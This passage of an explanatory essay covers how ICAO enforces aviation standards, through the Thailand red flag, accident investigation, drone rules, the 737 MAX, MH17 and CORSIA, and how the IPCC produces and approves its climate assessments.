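Other governments acted before ICAO made its warning public. In March 2015 Japan stopped Thai airlines from adding flights, and South Korea imposed restrictions too. This affected expanding airlines the most. NokScoot, a new low-cost carrier, had planned routes to both countries and had to look for passengers elsewhere. On 18 June, after Thailand had failed to resolve the significant safety concern in the time allowed, ICAO put a red flag beside the country's name on its public website.

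Thailand replaced the department with a new Civil Aviation Authority in October 2015. On 1 December the FAA downgraded the country to Category 2. Thai Airways had ended its Los Angeles service a few weeks earlier, so no Thai airline was then flying to the United States, but the downgrade prevented any from starting. The EU reviewed Thailand that month and decided against a ban.

The new authority brought in foreign specialists, recruited inspectors and made the airlines apply again for their certificates. In September 2017 it stopped international flights by airlines that had not yet qualified. ICAO removed the red flag the following month. The FAA did not restore the Category 1 rating until April 2025, more than nine years after the downgrade.

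ICAO identified the problem in its audit but imposed no penalty. The pressure came from governments that controlled access to places where Thai airlines wanted to fly, and it worked on a country that depends heavily on tourism and had a growing airline industry. A poor state with one small domestic airline would have had much less to lose and less money for foreign specialists.

The dates also show that the governments decided separately. Japan acted within weeks of the audit, the EU never imposed a ban, and the FAA kept its restriction for seven and a half years after ICAO was satisfied. Each could decide for itself because the Convention gives no central body the exclusive right to determine whether a state meets the minimum standards.

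### Accident investigation under Annex 13

Audits look for weak supervision before an accident happens. Investigators examine accidents afterwards, and their findings can prompt new standards. Under Annex 13, the sole purpose of an investigation is to prevent further accidents, not to apportion blame or liability. Courts can still do that in separate proceedings.

A practical reason for this separation is that the people who know most about an accident are often those who made the mistakes, and a mechanic who expects to go to prison for what he tells investigators will probably tell them nothing. Investigators also try to find out why a mistake was possible. If a pilot misread an instrument, they ask whether the display was confusing, whether the training covered it and whether the authority should have noticed.

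The state where the accident happened normally leads the investigation. The states that registered the aircraft, certified the airline, and designed and built the aircraft can each send a representative, who brings technical advisers. The investigators publish a final report, if possible within 12 months, and address safety recommendations to whoever could prevent a similar accident, such as an airline, a manufacturer, an authority or ICAO. A state that receives a recommendation doesn't have to accept it, but has 90 days to reply with what it will do or why it will do nothing.

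The collision of two Boeing 747s at Tenerife in 1977, which killed 583 people, shows how accident investigators' findings can change the common rules. A KLM crew began its take-off without clearance while a Pan Am aircraft was still on the runway. Shortly before, the controller had used the word "take-off" when giving the crew its route, and the co-pilot had then radioed an ambiguous phrase containing the same word. Spanish investigators recommended standard, unambiguous language. Under ICAO's radio procedures, controllers now use "take-off" only to give or cancel the clearance, and say "departure" at other times.

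This only works if states investigate accidents properly. Accident investigation was the lowest-scoring area in ICAO's audits in 2024, at 56%. Only 44% of states have an independent investigation authority. In the others, investigators may have to judge the colleagues who certified the airline. More than half of states lack the legal provisions needed to protect cockpit voice recordings. Only 38% have a process that ensures effective investigation of serious incidents, which are near-accidents from which states could learn the same lessons without anyone dying.

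Fewer than half of states have effective procedures for publishing a final accident report within 12 months, and late reports delay the lessons for everyone else. The International Air Transport Association (IATA), the airlines' trade body, has complained that such delays hold back safety improvements, according to AVweb's *IATA Reports Lower Accident Rate, Higher Fatalities In 2025*.

### Audits and accident rates

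Flying became much safer after 1999, and ICAO partly credits its audits. In its report for 2022 to 2024, ICAO used actual traffic to calculate how many fatal accidents later years would have had at the lowest yearly rate recorded between 1975 and 1999. That projected number rose with traffic, while the actual number fell.

The gap between the two curves measures the effect of the audits only if the accident rate would have stopped improving in 1999 without them. But the rate had been falling since the early jet age, with better engines, simulators and instruments that warn pilots of approaching terrain, and much of that equipment kept spreading through the world's fleets after 1999. ICAO itself lists technology and other safety measures as contributing factors. The comparison shows how much safety has improved, but not how much of the improvement is due to the audits.

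Recent years are even harder to interpret. ICAO counted 66 accidents in 2023, 95 in 2024 and 85 in 2025. The rate per million departures rose from 1.87 to 2.56 and then fell to 2.2, according to ICAO (2025) and its July 2026 release. Average audit scores rose slowly over the same period.

Fatal accidents fell from ten in 2024 to four in 2025, which ICAO called a significant achievement. The drop may have been partly luck. If 14 fatal accidents were spread at random over two equally risky years, a split at least this uneven would occur about 18% of the time. Deaths rose from 296 to 387 over the same period because a single accident in 2025 killed 260 people.

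The accident totals also depend on who counts. IATA (2026) recorded 51 accidents in 2025, a rate of 1.32 per million flights. Eight were fatal, twice the number of fatal accidents ICAO recorded. A study of the effect of audits could therefore start from quite different accident records for the same year.

Comparing regions instead of years does show weak oversight and high accident rates occurring together. African airlines had 7.86 accidents per million flights in 2025, about six times IATA's world rate, according to Cyprus Mail's *Flying remains the safest form of long distance travel* (2026). ICAO's two regions in sub-Saharan Africa also have the lowest scores for surveillance and for resolving safety issues. But a government that can't afford inspectors probably can't afford good radar, runway lighting or rescue services either, so poverty could produce both the low scores and the accidents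 even if inspections made no difference. The African rate is also based on only seven accidents, and it was 12.13 a year earlier.

Comparisons between airlines have a similar selection problem. IATA's members had 0.72 accidents per million flights in 2025, while non-members had 3.09. Members have to pass an industry audit of the airline itself, which may well make them safer, but airlines that were already well run are also more likely to apply and pass.

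Comparing a state's safety record before and after an audit can mislead. ICAO chooses which states to audit partly by risk, and an accident can itself bring in foreign inspectors, as it did in 1990. A state inspected after an unusually bad period will tend to have a better record afterwards even if nobody changes anything. Restrictions on its airlines may also reduce the number of flights, and therefore accidents, without making any single flight safer.

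Fatal accidents are now too rare to show whether better supervision reduces them in most individual states. At the worldwide rates of 2024 and 2025, a country with 100,000 departures a year would expect one fatal accident every 37 to 91 years. If better supervision halved that risk, the country's accident record would probably not show it within an inspector's career.

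## 2007 to 2026: where the aviation system was slow or failed

Fatal accidents are too rare to measure how well most states supervise aviation, so particular failures are a better guide to the system's weak points. Since 2007, ICAO has struggled to write rules for a new kind of aircraft, and its members have had to decide how far to trust one another's certificates. Members have also used ICAO's treaty against a state accused of shooting down an airliner, and used its standards to limit carbon emissions.

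### Remotely piloted aircraft

ICAO's Air Navigation Commission approved a study group on unmanned aircraft in April 2007. The group grew to include 18 states, among them the United States, China and Russia, and nine international organisations, according to UAS Vision, a drone news site. In 2009 it narrowed its work to remotely piloted aircraft, which a person on the ground flies over a radio link, because it had concluded that no other unmanned aircraft could share airspace and airports with ordinary traffic.

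The first standards applied from 15 November 2012. They required an international flight by a remotely piloted aircraft to have a certified aircraft, a licensed pilot and a certified operator. ICAO had settled the principle in five and a half years, but the detailed rules took much longer. The Council adopted a framework for remote pilots' licences in 2018 and then turned to airworthiness (Uniting Aviation, *ICAO Council makes progress on new remotely piloted aircraft system standards*). It adopted the rules for operators only in the spring of 2024 (ICAO, 2024), 17 years after the study group began.

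Many experts had to agree. Consultations on the operating rules alone took eight rounds and involved about 15 panels and other groups, according to Unmanned Airspace's *ICAO RPAS panel approves Annex 6 Part IV*. Most of the annexes contain rules that assume a pilot in the cockpit, and some are hard to replace. A pilot on board can look out for other traffic, but a remote pilot needs sensors that detect it and a link that responds quickly. Fighter pilots intercepting an airliner signal to it by rocking their wings, but an aircraft with nobody on board can't answer, and its collision-avoidance system may steer it away from the fighter.

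Diotalevi (2026), who represents the world federation of air traffic controllers' associations on ICAO's expert panel, gives a critical account of this work in *Report of the IFATCA Representative on the ICAO Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems*. After three papers from the federation, the panel's chair acknowledged problems with how the separate rules fitted together, and Diotalevi led a test of the whole set. At the request of ICAO's staff, the testers looked for gaps in the rules but did not assess whether they were safe.

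He also reports that controllers may have to keep remotely piloted aircraft further from other traffic, especially near airports, because the radio link delays the pilot's response. The panel had assumed from the start that controllers would notice no difference between these aircraft and others. The size of this problem is uncertain, because controllers have an interest in avoiding extra work and the panel has not yet published its final results on separation.

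The operating rules took effect in July 2024 and were due to apply from 26 November 2026, according to Uniting Aviation's *paving the way for safe and efficient remotely piloted aircraft systems*. But the panel did not approve the last of the related rules, on matters such as air traffic control, until March 2026, so the Air Navigation Commission recommended postponing the start to November 2030. A postponement was on the ICAO Council's agenda for the session that ended on 2 April 2026, and the EU's draft position was to support it, according to the Council of the European Union's *EU coordination for the 237th session of the ICAO Council* (2026). A start in 2030 would come more than 23 years after the study group's approval.

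In 2022 the United States gave ICAO's Assembly a list of features that make a standard hard to introduce on time. They include changes to several annexes at once, equipment that manufacturers still have to design, and a role for companies that aviation authorities do not regulate. The drone rules can involve all three, including the last because a telecommunications company may run the radio link. The Council was also due to review a preliminary report on unrealistic start dates in general at the same 2026 session.

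Defenders can point out that the delay has probably harmed trade more than safety. Article 8 of the Chicago Convention forbids flying a pilotless aircraft over another state's territory without that state's special permission, so these flights remain banned by default until common rules exist. Most drones never cross a border, and governments have regulated them without waiting for ICAO. The United States issued general rules for small commercial drones in 2016, and common EU rules applied from the end of 2020.

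A drawback of slow international rulemaking is that national rules may diverge first. In October 2026, ICAO's Legal Committee still saw a need to work out how the Convention applies to aircraft without a pilot on board, partly to avoid fragmented national rules. *ICAO prepares international legal framework for transformative changes in civil aviation* (Thome, 2026) reproduces the committee's conclusions.

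### The Boeing 737 MAX

Most aviation authorities accept the FAA's approval of a new Boeing design after a limited review of their own. Two 737 MAX crashes showed the risk of this arrangement. Lion Air flight 610 crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed near Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing all 157. On both flights, a false reading from a single sensor triggered MCAS, a program that adjusts the tail to push the nose down. MCAS activated repeatedly, and the crews lost control.

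Boeing had added MCAS because the MAX's larger engines changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. During development, the company extended the program to lower speeds and let it move the tail about four times as far in one step. The FAA agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. In a settlement with American prosecutors in January 2021, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived FAA officials about the extension to lower speeds. Those officials were responsible for training requirements.

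Boeing's employees also did much of the checking. American law lets the FAA authorise a manufacturer's staff to confirm on its behalf that a design meets the rules. After the crashes, experts from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities reviewed the certification. They concluded in October 2019 that the FAA had known too little about MCAS, and had been too little involved, to assess it independently. They also found signs that Boeing had put undue pressure on employees acting for the FAA.

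No major authority grounded the aircraft after the first crash. Indonesian investigators published a preliminary report within a month, and the FAA told airlines how crews should respond to the fault. In December 2018 the FAA estimated in an internal analysis that, without a fix, the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software.

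After the second crash, other governments acted before the United States did. China grounded the MAX on 11 March 2019, and the EU closed its airspace to it on 12 March. The FAA said that day that it saw no basis for grounding the aircraft, then grounded it on 13 March, a few hours after Canada acted. No state needed ICAO's permission, because each controls its own airspace.

Boeing changed MCAS to compare two sensors and limited how far and how often it could act. The FAA required simulator training for pilots. In December 2020, Congress passed a law that requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information and gives the FAA more control over the manufacturers' employees who act on its behalf. Foreign authorities became less willing to follow the FAA's judgement. The FAA cleared the MAX in November 2020, the EU did so in January 2021 after its own tests, and Chinese airlines resumed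 passenger flights with it only in January 2023.

In January 2020, an expert committee appointed by the US transportation secretary found the certification system effective overall and delegation an essential part of it. This view has a practical basis, since the people who understand a new airliner best usually work for its maker, and the FAA had delegated work for decades while flying became safer. But delegation needs someone at the regulator who can tell when the maker is wrong. Oversight remained a problem after the reforms. In January 2024, a panel blew out of a MAX in flight because bolts were missing, and American investigators named weak FAA oversight as a contributing factor.

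The groundings are better evidence for the system's defenders, because they show that a state can recognize another state's certificates and still protect itself when it has good reason for doubt. But states did not ground the aircraft until more than four months after the first crash, when a second had already killed 157 people.

### Flight MH17 and the ICAO Council

ICAO's standards exclude military aircraft, but Article 3 *bis* of the Convention obliges every state to refrain from using weapons against civil aircraft in flight. States agreed on the article in 1984, after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people on board.

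On 17 July 2014 a missile brought down Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine, killing all 298 people on board. A Dutch court convicted three men in their absence in November 2022. Russia denies any involvement. Australia and the Netherlands had already brought a case against Russia in March 2022 under Article 84 of the Convention, which lets ICAO's Council decide disputes that states can't settle by negotiation. In May 2025 the Council found that Russia had breached its obligations. ICAO had never before decided the merits of a dispute between member states.

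The Council also called for Russia to negotiate with Australia and the Netherlands over reparations. Russia appealed to the International Court of Justice in September 2025 and filed its written case on 29 June 2026, according to *ICAO chooses to simply rubber-stamp MH17 crash investigation*, a report by the Russian state news agency TASS. Under Article 86, an appeal suspends a decision of this kind until the Court rules. The finding in favour of the victims' families therefore has no legal effect for now, more than twelve years after the plane was shot down.

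Even a final victory could be enforced only in limited ways. Article 87 obliges states to close their airspace to an airline that defies a final decision, but the defendant here is a government. Article 88 allows the Assembly to suspend a defaulting state's vote. The Court's judgments bind states, but it has no direct way to enforce them, as *МИД России*, a report in the Russian newspaper Коммерсантъ, notes. The UN Security Council could act on a judgment, but Russia has a veto there.

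Russia objects that Council members represent governments and are not independent judges. This is true in every dispute the Council hears, though the appeal partly addresses the objection by putting the case before professional judges. Russia also complains that ICAO relied on Dutch-led investigations and ignored Ukraine's failure to close its airspace completely. But Russia stopped taking part in the proceedings in 2024, giving up its chance to contest the evidence before the Council.

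The case has coincided with Russia's loss of influence in ICAO. Russia lost elections to the Council in 2022 and 2025. In November 2026 it did not field a candidate after Ukraine, the United States and European states took a joint position, according to УНН's *Украина и партнеры дожали* (2026), a Ukrainian agency report. Supporters of the procedure can also say that it produced a formal finding against a large military power, which most international bodies never do.

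The rule shows little sign of deterring armed forces in a conflict. Iranian air defences shot down a Ukrainian airliner in January 2020, killing 176 people. Since MH17, ICAO has given states more guidance on flights near conflict zones, but in October 2026 the airlines' association IATA was still asking governments to comply better with their duty to share information on the risks. Interference with satellite navigation is also a growing danger, and ICAO's Council has asked its staff to examine when it might legally count as an attack on civil aviation.

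Disputes of this kind also take time away from ICAO's technical work. In September 2026, its director of legal affairs said that over the past two or three years, shootdowns, airspace closures and quarrels over environmental rules had increasingly distracted the governing bodies from work on standards. The aviation research company CAPA quotes him in *ICAO director of legal affairs* (2026).

#### Weak enforcement of the rules of the air

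Enforcement can also be poor without conflict. In October 2026 ICAO described countries' enforcement of the rules of the air under Article 12 as "inconsistent" and said "coordination is often lacking" (CAPA, *ICAO proposes solutions to improve enforcement of the 'Rules of the Air'*).

If a foreign crew breaks a rule, the state that sees the violation has to find the right official in the state that can punish it. The Legal Committee proposed a communication platform to help with this, along with the first guidance on carrying out Article 12. It also considered that states can meet their duty through administrative penalties, civil actions or education, and need not always bring criminal charges. This may encourage authorities to act on minor cases that no prosecutor would take up. But the new tools are non-binding, as Thome notes, and the Council still has to review them. Enforcement is therefore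 still not uniform, even though states cannot opt out of the rules over the high seas.

### Carbon standards and offsets

ICAO regulates aircraft emissions through the same procedure it uses for safety. In 2017 the Council adopted its first carbon dioxide standard, which limits the fuel an aircraft burns in cruise relative to its size. The standard applied to new designs from 2020 and was to cover newly built aircraft of older designs from 2028. When the US Environmental Protection Agency put it into American law in January 2021, the agency expected no reduction in emissions, because manufacturers' aircraft would meet the limits anyway.

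The Council tightened the standard on 27 March 2026. The limit for new designs becomes 10% stricter from 2031, and a separate stricter limit applies to new deliveries of existing types from 2035. CAPA's *ICAO adopts 'much more demanding environmental rules' for new aircraft* (2026) also reports that the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, found that gains in fuel efficiency had levelled off after 2020 and argued that only a limit 15% stricter would prompt new designs. The long lead time weakens the rule further. An airliner delivered in 2034 can easily stay in service past 2055, and the standard does not require its owner to retire it.

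ICAO defends the revised rules as technically sound and realistic for regulators and manufacturers in every region (statement reproduced in Italian in MD80.it's *ICAO*, 2026). Manufacturers benefit from a single standard because they sell the same aircraft worldwide. That gives states a reason to adopt one, but not to make it strict.

ICAO's other main climate measure, the Carbon Offsetting and Reduction Scheme for International Aviation (CORSIA), deals with emissions from flights. Member states approved it in 2016. Airlines report their emissions, and if the total on covered routes exceeds a baseline, they must buy credits that represent cuts made elsewhere. A route is covered only if the states at both ends take part. Participation was voluntary until 2027, and China, India and Russia stayed out. After the pandemic reduced traffic in 2020, the Council changed the baseline to 2019 emissions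 alone. Emissions stayed below that level from 2021 to 2023, so airlines had nothing to offset for those years.

In 2012 the EU tried to go further by charging airlines for emissions from entire flights to and from Europe, including the parts outside its airspace. China told its airlines not to comply, and Congress authorised the US government to forbid American airlines from taking part. The EU then limited the charge to flights within Europe while ICAO negotiated a global scheme.

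In July 2026 the European Commission again held back from extending its emissions trading system to the full length of international flights. In TTR Weekly's *AAPA statement on emissions trading system* (2026), Asia-Pacific airlines welcomed the decision but shared ICAO's concern that any unilateral European extension would duplicate CORSIA. They argued that regional measures could undermine the global one. CORSIA required no offsets from anyone in its first three years, though its defenders can fairly say that a weak scheme with many members is a base to build on, and that the EU's stricter scheme provoked retaliation.

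The contrast with safety standards comes from who is harmed when an airline ignores the rule. An airline that neglects maintenance puts its own passengers, aircraft and reputation at risk. An airline that emits more carbon dioxide pays for the extra fuel, but the climate damage falls on the whole world. If its government stays out of a scheme, it keeps the economic benefit of cheap flights, and other states have no settled right to turn its aircraft away for staying out.

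### When the aviation system works well

Aviation standards are most effective when a government soon loses something by ignoring them, as Thailand did when other states restricted its airlines. A state also has reason to follow safety standards before anyone inspects it if its airlines, passengers and tourist trade depend on safe flying. Governments have neither of these incentives to offset aviation emissions.

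ICAO can also set standards faster when engineers already know what works. In its guidance, the Assembly asks ICAO for "broad, mature and stable provisions". The drone rules and the rules on distress transmitters after MH370 both required technology that was still developing. Delay is tolerable with drones because states may keep them out until the rules are ready. That safeguard would not work for a product that was already in use everywhere by then.

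Trust in certificates depends on regulators who can challenge the manufacturer, and on other states with enough expertise to notice when a regulator has failed. Those states also need a way to act quickly on their doubts, as they did when they closed their airspace to the Boeing 737 MAX. Accidents make such doubts hard to ignore, because a crash is public and investigators can usually recover the evidence. States would have much less to act on if a fault caused no visible accident.

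The system is weakest when a government values another goal more than access to foreign airspace. After invading Ukraine in 2022, Russia violated the Convention by putting hundreds of leased foreign aircraft on its own register without the consent of the states where they were registered. ICAO gave it the same public red flag that Thailand had received. Western governments had already closed their airspace to Russian airlines because of the war, so the red flag could cause little further loss of access, and the airlines kept flying the aircraft.

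## From 1988: how the IPCC turns research into text that governments accept

Governments can't use a vote to settle how much the Earth will warm, as they can with an aviation standard. Even so, the IPCC's members are governments, which decide what its reports cover and approve its summaries sentence by sentence. They chose this arrangement after a small expert group, set up without them, had little influence.

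### Why governments did not leave it to scientists

In 1985 the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) and the International Council of Scientific Unions convened climate researchers in Villach, Austria. The researchers, who attended in a personal capacity, concluded that the first half of the twenty-first century would bring the largest rise in global temperature in human history. In 1986 the three organisations set up a standing group of six experts to follow up.

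According to Agrawala (1997), in *Explaining the Evolution of the IPCC Structure and Process*, the group had no money, no specific mandate and no duty to report to any government. One close observer compared its members to private consultants for the heads of the three organisations. The officials who would have to carry out any climate policy knew little about the group's work.

UNEP's director, Mostafa Tolba, wanted to go straight to a treaty, as governments had just done for the ozone layer. He wrote to the US Secretary of State to urge action, and his letter exposed a disagreement within the American government. The Department of Energy would not accept the Villach report as grounds for a treaty because government officials had not prepared it. The Environmental Protection Agency and the State Department favoured a treaty but wanted governments to help assess the disputed science first.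 The White House thought the evidence was inconclusive and the likely measures would be expensive.

All of them could accept an "intergovernmental mechanism" to assess the science. It let the sceptics put off action, and it gave supporters of a treaty a way to involve other governments. The United States was the UN's largest funder, so its proposal was influential. WMO's governing bodies took up the proposal in mid-1987, and UNEP's followed. Agrawala shows that WMO made the decision a year before the hot American summer of 1988 and the large climate conference in Toronto that June, which some accounts credit for the IPCC's creation.

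Many poorer countries had their own reason for wanting to take part. Bert Bolin, the Swedish meteorologist who became the IPCC's first chair, told a colleague in the mid-1980s that many countries "simply don't trust assessments in which their scientists and policymakers have not participated". Skodvin's *Origin and Design* quotes the remark as one explanation for the IPCC's form. A climate treaty would also affect energy use in every economy, so it needed much wider support than earlier agreements on acid rain or ozone.

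Skodvin's less generous explanation is that the United States probably also wanted more control over any discussion of policy. The design was risky too, because no earlier environmental assessment on this scale had given governments such a role. Many people believed, and many still do, that science has more influence when scientists keep their distance from politics.

There is some evidence that the IPCC's intergovernmental form helped the climate negotiations. Jean Ripert, who chaired the talks for the 1992 climate treaty, said it had educated many officials about the problem and made them more willing to negotiate. He was well placed to know, but this is one participant's recollection, and nobody can say whether governments would have signed the treaty if the IPCC had taken another form.

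### The parts of the IPCC

The "panel" in the IPCC's name consists of its 195 member governments. They meet in plenary about twice a year to decide which reports to produce, agree on budgets and accept finished work.

At the start of each round of reports, governments elect a Bureau of experts to lead the scientific work. It includes the IPCC's chair and vice-chairs and the leaders of three working groups:

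- *Working Group I* assesses the physical science of climate change.
- *Working Group II* assesses its effects, and how people and nature can adapt.
- *Working Group III* assesses ways to limit it.

At the first plenary in November 1988, Tolba suggested dividing the work among three groups, covering science, effects and responses. Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States each chaired one group. Today each group has one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country.

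The IPCC's permanent staff is tiny, with 15 people in the Geneva secretariat according to Hughes's *Understanding lessons from the IPCC to inform AMR panel* (AMR stands for antimicrobial resistance). Each working group also has a technical support unit of five to ten people, which organises the authors and keeps them to deadlines. The government of the group's developed-country co-chair pays for the unit, and Hughes found that this has tended to give that co-chair's institution and research networks more influence over the report.

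Most of the volunteer authors work for universities or government laboratories, which in effect donate their time. This keeps the IPCC cheap and makes it hard for a government to buy a conclusion by funding it. But it also favours researchers whose employers can spare them for several years and whose libraries subscribe to the necessary journals.

### One report from start to finish

Working Group I's report of August 2021 on the physical science of climate change went through every step of the procedure.

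#### Outline and authors

Experts met in Addis Ababa in May 2017 to draft an outline, and governments approved it that September. Under the IPCC's (2013) procedures, governments, observer organisations and the Bureau can nominate people for such a meeting, and the Bureau chooses who attends. The outline sets what each chapter must cover, so governments have their first chance to include or leave out a subject before the chapters are written.

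A call for authors followed within days, and governments and observer organisations had six weeks to nominate people. In January 2018 the Bureau chose 234 experts from 64 countries. Of these, 31 were coordinating lead authors, who run the chapters, and 167 were lead authors, who write them with the coordinators. The other 36 were review editors, who check that the authors deal properly with comments. Another 615 researchers contributed material when the authors asked for it.

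The procedures tell the Bureau to aim for a range of scientific views, regions and levels of experience, and a balance of men and women. According to the IPCC, 41% of the experts in this case came from developing countries and economies in transition (mostly former communist states), 63% had never worked on an IPCC report and 28% were women. A government can nominate scientists but can't appoint them.

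#### Drafts and review

The authors assessed more than 14,000 publications available by 31 January 2021. They rely mainly on peer-reviewed research, which other specialists have checked before publication. They may use other material if they can justify it and reviewers can obtain it. When competing views have significant support, the authors must describe those views and the arguments for them.

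They then sent out three successive texts for comment:

| Text | Who could comment | When | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft of the report | Experts | April–June 2019 | 23,462 |
| Second draft, with the first draft of the summary | Experts and governments | March–June 2020 | 51,387 |
| Final draft of the summary | Governments | May–June 2021 | 3,158 |

According to the IPCC's *Preface* to the report, 1,891 individual experts and 47 governments submitted 78,007 comments in total. Authors must respond to every comment but don't have to accept it. The IPCC publishes the drafts, the comments and the responses after the report is finished, so anyone can check how the authors dealt with an objection.

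The number of governments that commented is a better measure of rigour than the number of comments, because a corrected comma counts as much as a challenge to a main finding. About three quarters of the IPCC's member governments sent no written comments on this report, so the approval session was their main chance to influence it.

#### Approval and acceptance

Working Group I's full 2021 report has about 2,500 pages, and its Summary for Policymakers has about 30. The group approved the summary line by line between 26 July and 6 August 2021, in the IPCC's first online approval session. About 300 delegates took part, according to IISD's *IPCC assessment of climate change science finds many changes are irreversible* (2021). The meetings took more than 186 hours, or roughly six hours for each page of the summary.

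On the last day, governments also accepted the full report, which completed the process. It had taken four years and three months from the meeting in Addis Ababa, about twice as long as ICAO typically takes to bring a standard from proposal to adoption. The pandemic accounted for four months of this.

### How line-by-line approval works

The working group's co-chairs write the draft summary with the authors and preside over the session that approves it. Delegates go through the text one sentence at a time. They can ask for a clearer phrase, an extra qualification or a different order, and authors in the meeting explain what the chapters support. When delegates can't agree, the chair usually sends the sentence to a smaller "contact group", which works out a new version and brings it back. QUNO, the Quakers' office at the United Nations, observed a session in 2022 and reported that most changes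 in wording come from these groups. Observers could attend the groups only if no government objected, and could not speak.

Governments decide by consensus rather than by majority. Under the IPCC's principles, delegates who can't agree on a report explain their differing views and can ask for them to be recorded. They try hard to avoid this, since the summary is useful largely because every government has agreed to it. Hughes concludes that the need for consensus forces a session to accommodate every strongly held objection that a government voices. A single determined delegation can therefore hold up a sentence for hours.

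Summaries usually get longer during government review and approval. *A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries* (Mach, Freeman and colleagues, 2016) compared successive versions and found that the text grew by 17 to 53% in recent assessment reports. This is probably because adding a clause to satisfy one delegate is easier than persuading another to give one up.

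### What governments can change and what authors can refuse

The IPCC uses three words for government agreement, and each gives governments a different degree of control over the text.

- *Approval* means that delegates have discussed and agreed on every line. It applies to a Summary for Policymakers.
- *Adoption* means that they have gone through a text section by section. It applies mainly to the longer part of the synthesis report, which combines the findings of all three working groups.
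- *Acceptance* means that they have not discussed the text line by line but agree that it gives a "comprehensive, objective and balanced view" of its subject. It applies to the chapters of a working group's report.

Governments can therefore rewrite, shorten, move or delete any sentence in a summary, as long as the result is consistent with the chapters. They can't edit the chapters this way. Lead authors are responsible for their content, and a government that dislikes a chapter can comment on its drafts or, in the extreme case, oppose acceptance of the whole report.

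After governments have accepted a report, authors may still change the chapters where needed to match the approved summary, but they must list these changes in writing. According to the IPCC (2024), the only other changes they may make are corrections to grammar and minor editorial points. This lets wording that governments have agreed on pass back into text written by scientists. It doesn't entitle governments to a new finding, because the summary must itself agree with the facts in the chapters.

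The authors' power to refuse is less formal than many descriptions of the IPCC suggest. The procedures state only that coordinating lead authors "should be consulted" to make sure the summary is consistent with the report, and don't give authors a vote. But approval, by definition, requires this consistency, so if authors explain that a proposed sentence contradicts their chapter, delegates can't properly approve it.

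Authors can keep a false statement out of the summary more easily than they can keep a true but unwelcome one in. Suppose a draft summary assigns "high confidence" to a finding and a delegate asks for "medium confidence". The authors can refuse, because their chapter assigns the same rating as the draft and presents the evidence. The delegate may then argue that the sentence is misleading without more context. If no version satisfies everyone, the session may drop the sentence, and no rule lets the authors restore it.

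A finding deleted from the summary remains in the chapter, where researchers and journalists can find it. That limits the harm from deleting it, though most officials read only the summary.

### Calibrated language

Delegates can argue over "high" and "medium" because the IPCC gives these words fixed meanings. If one chapter used "likely" for a 60% chance and another for a 95% chance, a reader could not compare their findings. The IPCC has given all its authors guidance on uncertainty since the third assessment report (2001), but the working groups still used the terms differently in the fourth (2007). *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) set out a common system, and authors used its main scales again for the 2021 report.

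#### Confidence

Authors first rate the *evidence* for a finding as limited, medium or robust, based on its amount, type, quality and consistency. They then rate the *agreement* as low, medium or high. If five studies reach the same result using one satellite record, agreement is high, but the evidence may still be limited because a fault in the satellite would affect all five. Evidence is usually strongest when several independent methods give the same answer.

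The authors use these two judgements to assign one of five levels of *confidence*: very low, low, medium, high or very high. No formula converts the judgements into a confidence level, and two teams could reasonably choose different levels for the same combination. More evidence and more agreement should generally lead to more confidence. Where evidence and agreement are both weak, authors report only the two judgements, for example "limited evidence, low agreement".

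Confidence is separate from probability. A person can have very high confidence that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, because the evidence about coins is excellent even though the next toss is uncertain.

#### Likelihood

Where authors can put a number on the uncertainty, they use a second scale:

| Term | Probability of the outcome |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
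| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

Authors may also use "extremely likely" (95–100%), "more likely than not" (above 50%) and "extremely unlikely" (0–5%). The categories overlap, so anything "very likely" is also "likely". Authors should choose the most informative term, and they may not use "about as likely as not" to mean that they don't know. The probabilities can come from statistics, models or a structured survey of experts.

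Authors should normally give a likelihood only if their confidence in it is high or very high, and then they needn't state the confidence. Where the evidence is overwhelming, they can drop both qualifiers. In the 2021 summary, for example, they wrote that it is "unequivocal" that human influence has warmed the atmosphere, ocean and land.

Mastrandrea and colleagues also warn that groups of authors tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it, so each author might write down an estimate before the discussion starts. Authors also have to provide a "traceable account" in the chapter, which explains how they got from the evidence to the wording. These precautions make a rating such as "likely" easier to check, but it is still a judgement rather than a measurement, and it depends on which experts were on the panel.

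### An example: climate sensitivity

Equilibrium climate sensitivity is the warming that would eventually follow if the amount of carbon dioxide in the air doubled and stayed at that level. It strongly affects how much warming a given amount of emissions will cause. Nobody can measure it directly, because scientists can't run a controlled experiment on the whole planet.

In 2013 the IPCC gave a likely range of 1.5–4.5°C for the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere, the same range that an American scientific committee had suggested in 1979. The 2021 report narrowed it to 2.5–4°C, and chapter 7 of that report explains how the IPCC combined several kinds of evidence.

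The first was the physics of the atmosphere. Doubling carbon dioxide makes the Earth retain about 3.93 watts more per square metre. As the planet warms it radiates more heat to space, but some of its responses, such as extra water vapour and melting ice, work the other way. The authors estimated that, after all these effects, the Earth loses about 1.16 watts more per square metre for each degree of warming. Warming stops when the extra loss equals the extra heat retained:

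Climate sensitivity = 3.93 ÷ 1.16 ≈ 3.4°C

The second number is the uncertain one, mainly because of clouds. The authors judged it likely to lie between 0.78 and 1.54, which gives sensitivities between about 5.0°C and 2.6°C, so on this evidence alone the upper limit remains high. When the divisor is small, a small error in it changes the result a lot, which is one reason researchers had found high values so difficult to rule out.

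The second line of evidence was the record of measured temperatures. The world had warmed by about 1.1°C since the late nineteenth century, and the oceans had absorbed much heat. This much warming is hard to explain if sensitivity is very low. The record is less useful for ruling out high sensitivity, because air pollution has offset part of the warming and the oceans have not finished warming.

Evidence from past climates helped limit the upper end of the range for climate sensitivity. At the coldest point of the last ice age, about 20,000 years ago, the world was roughly 5–7°C colder, and researchers know fairly well how much carbon dioxide the air held and how far the ice sheets reached. If sensitivity were very high, those conditions should have made the planet colder than it was.

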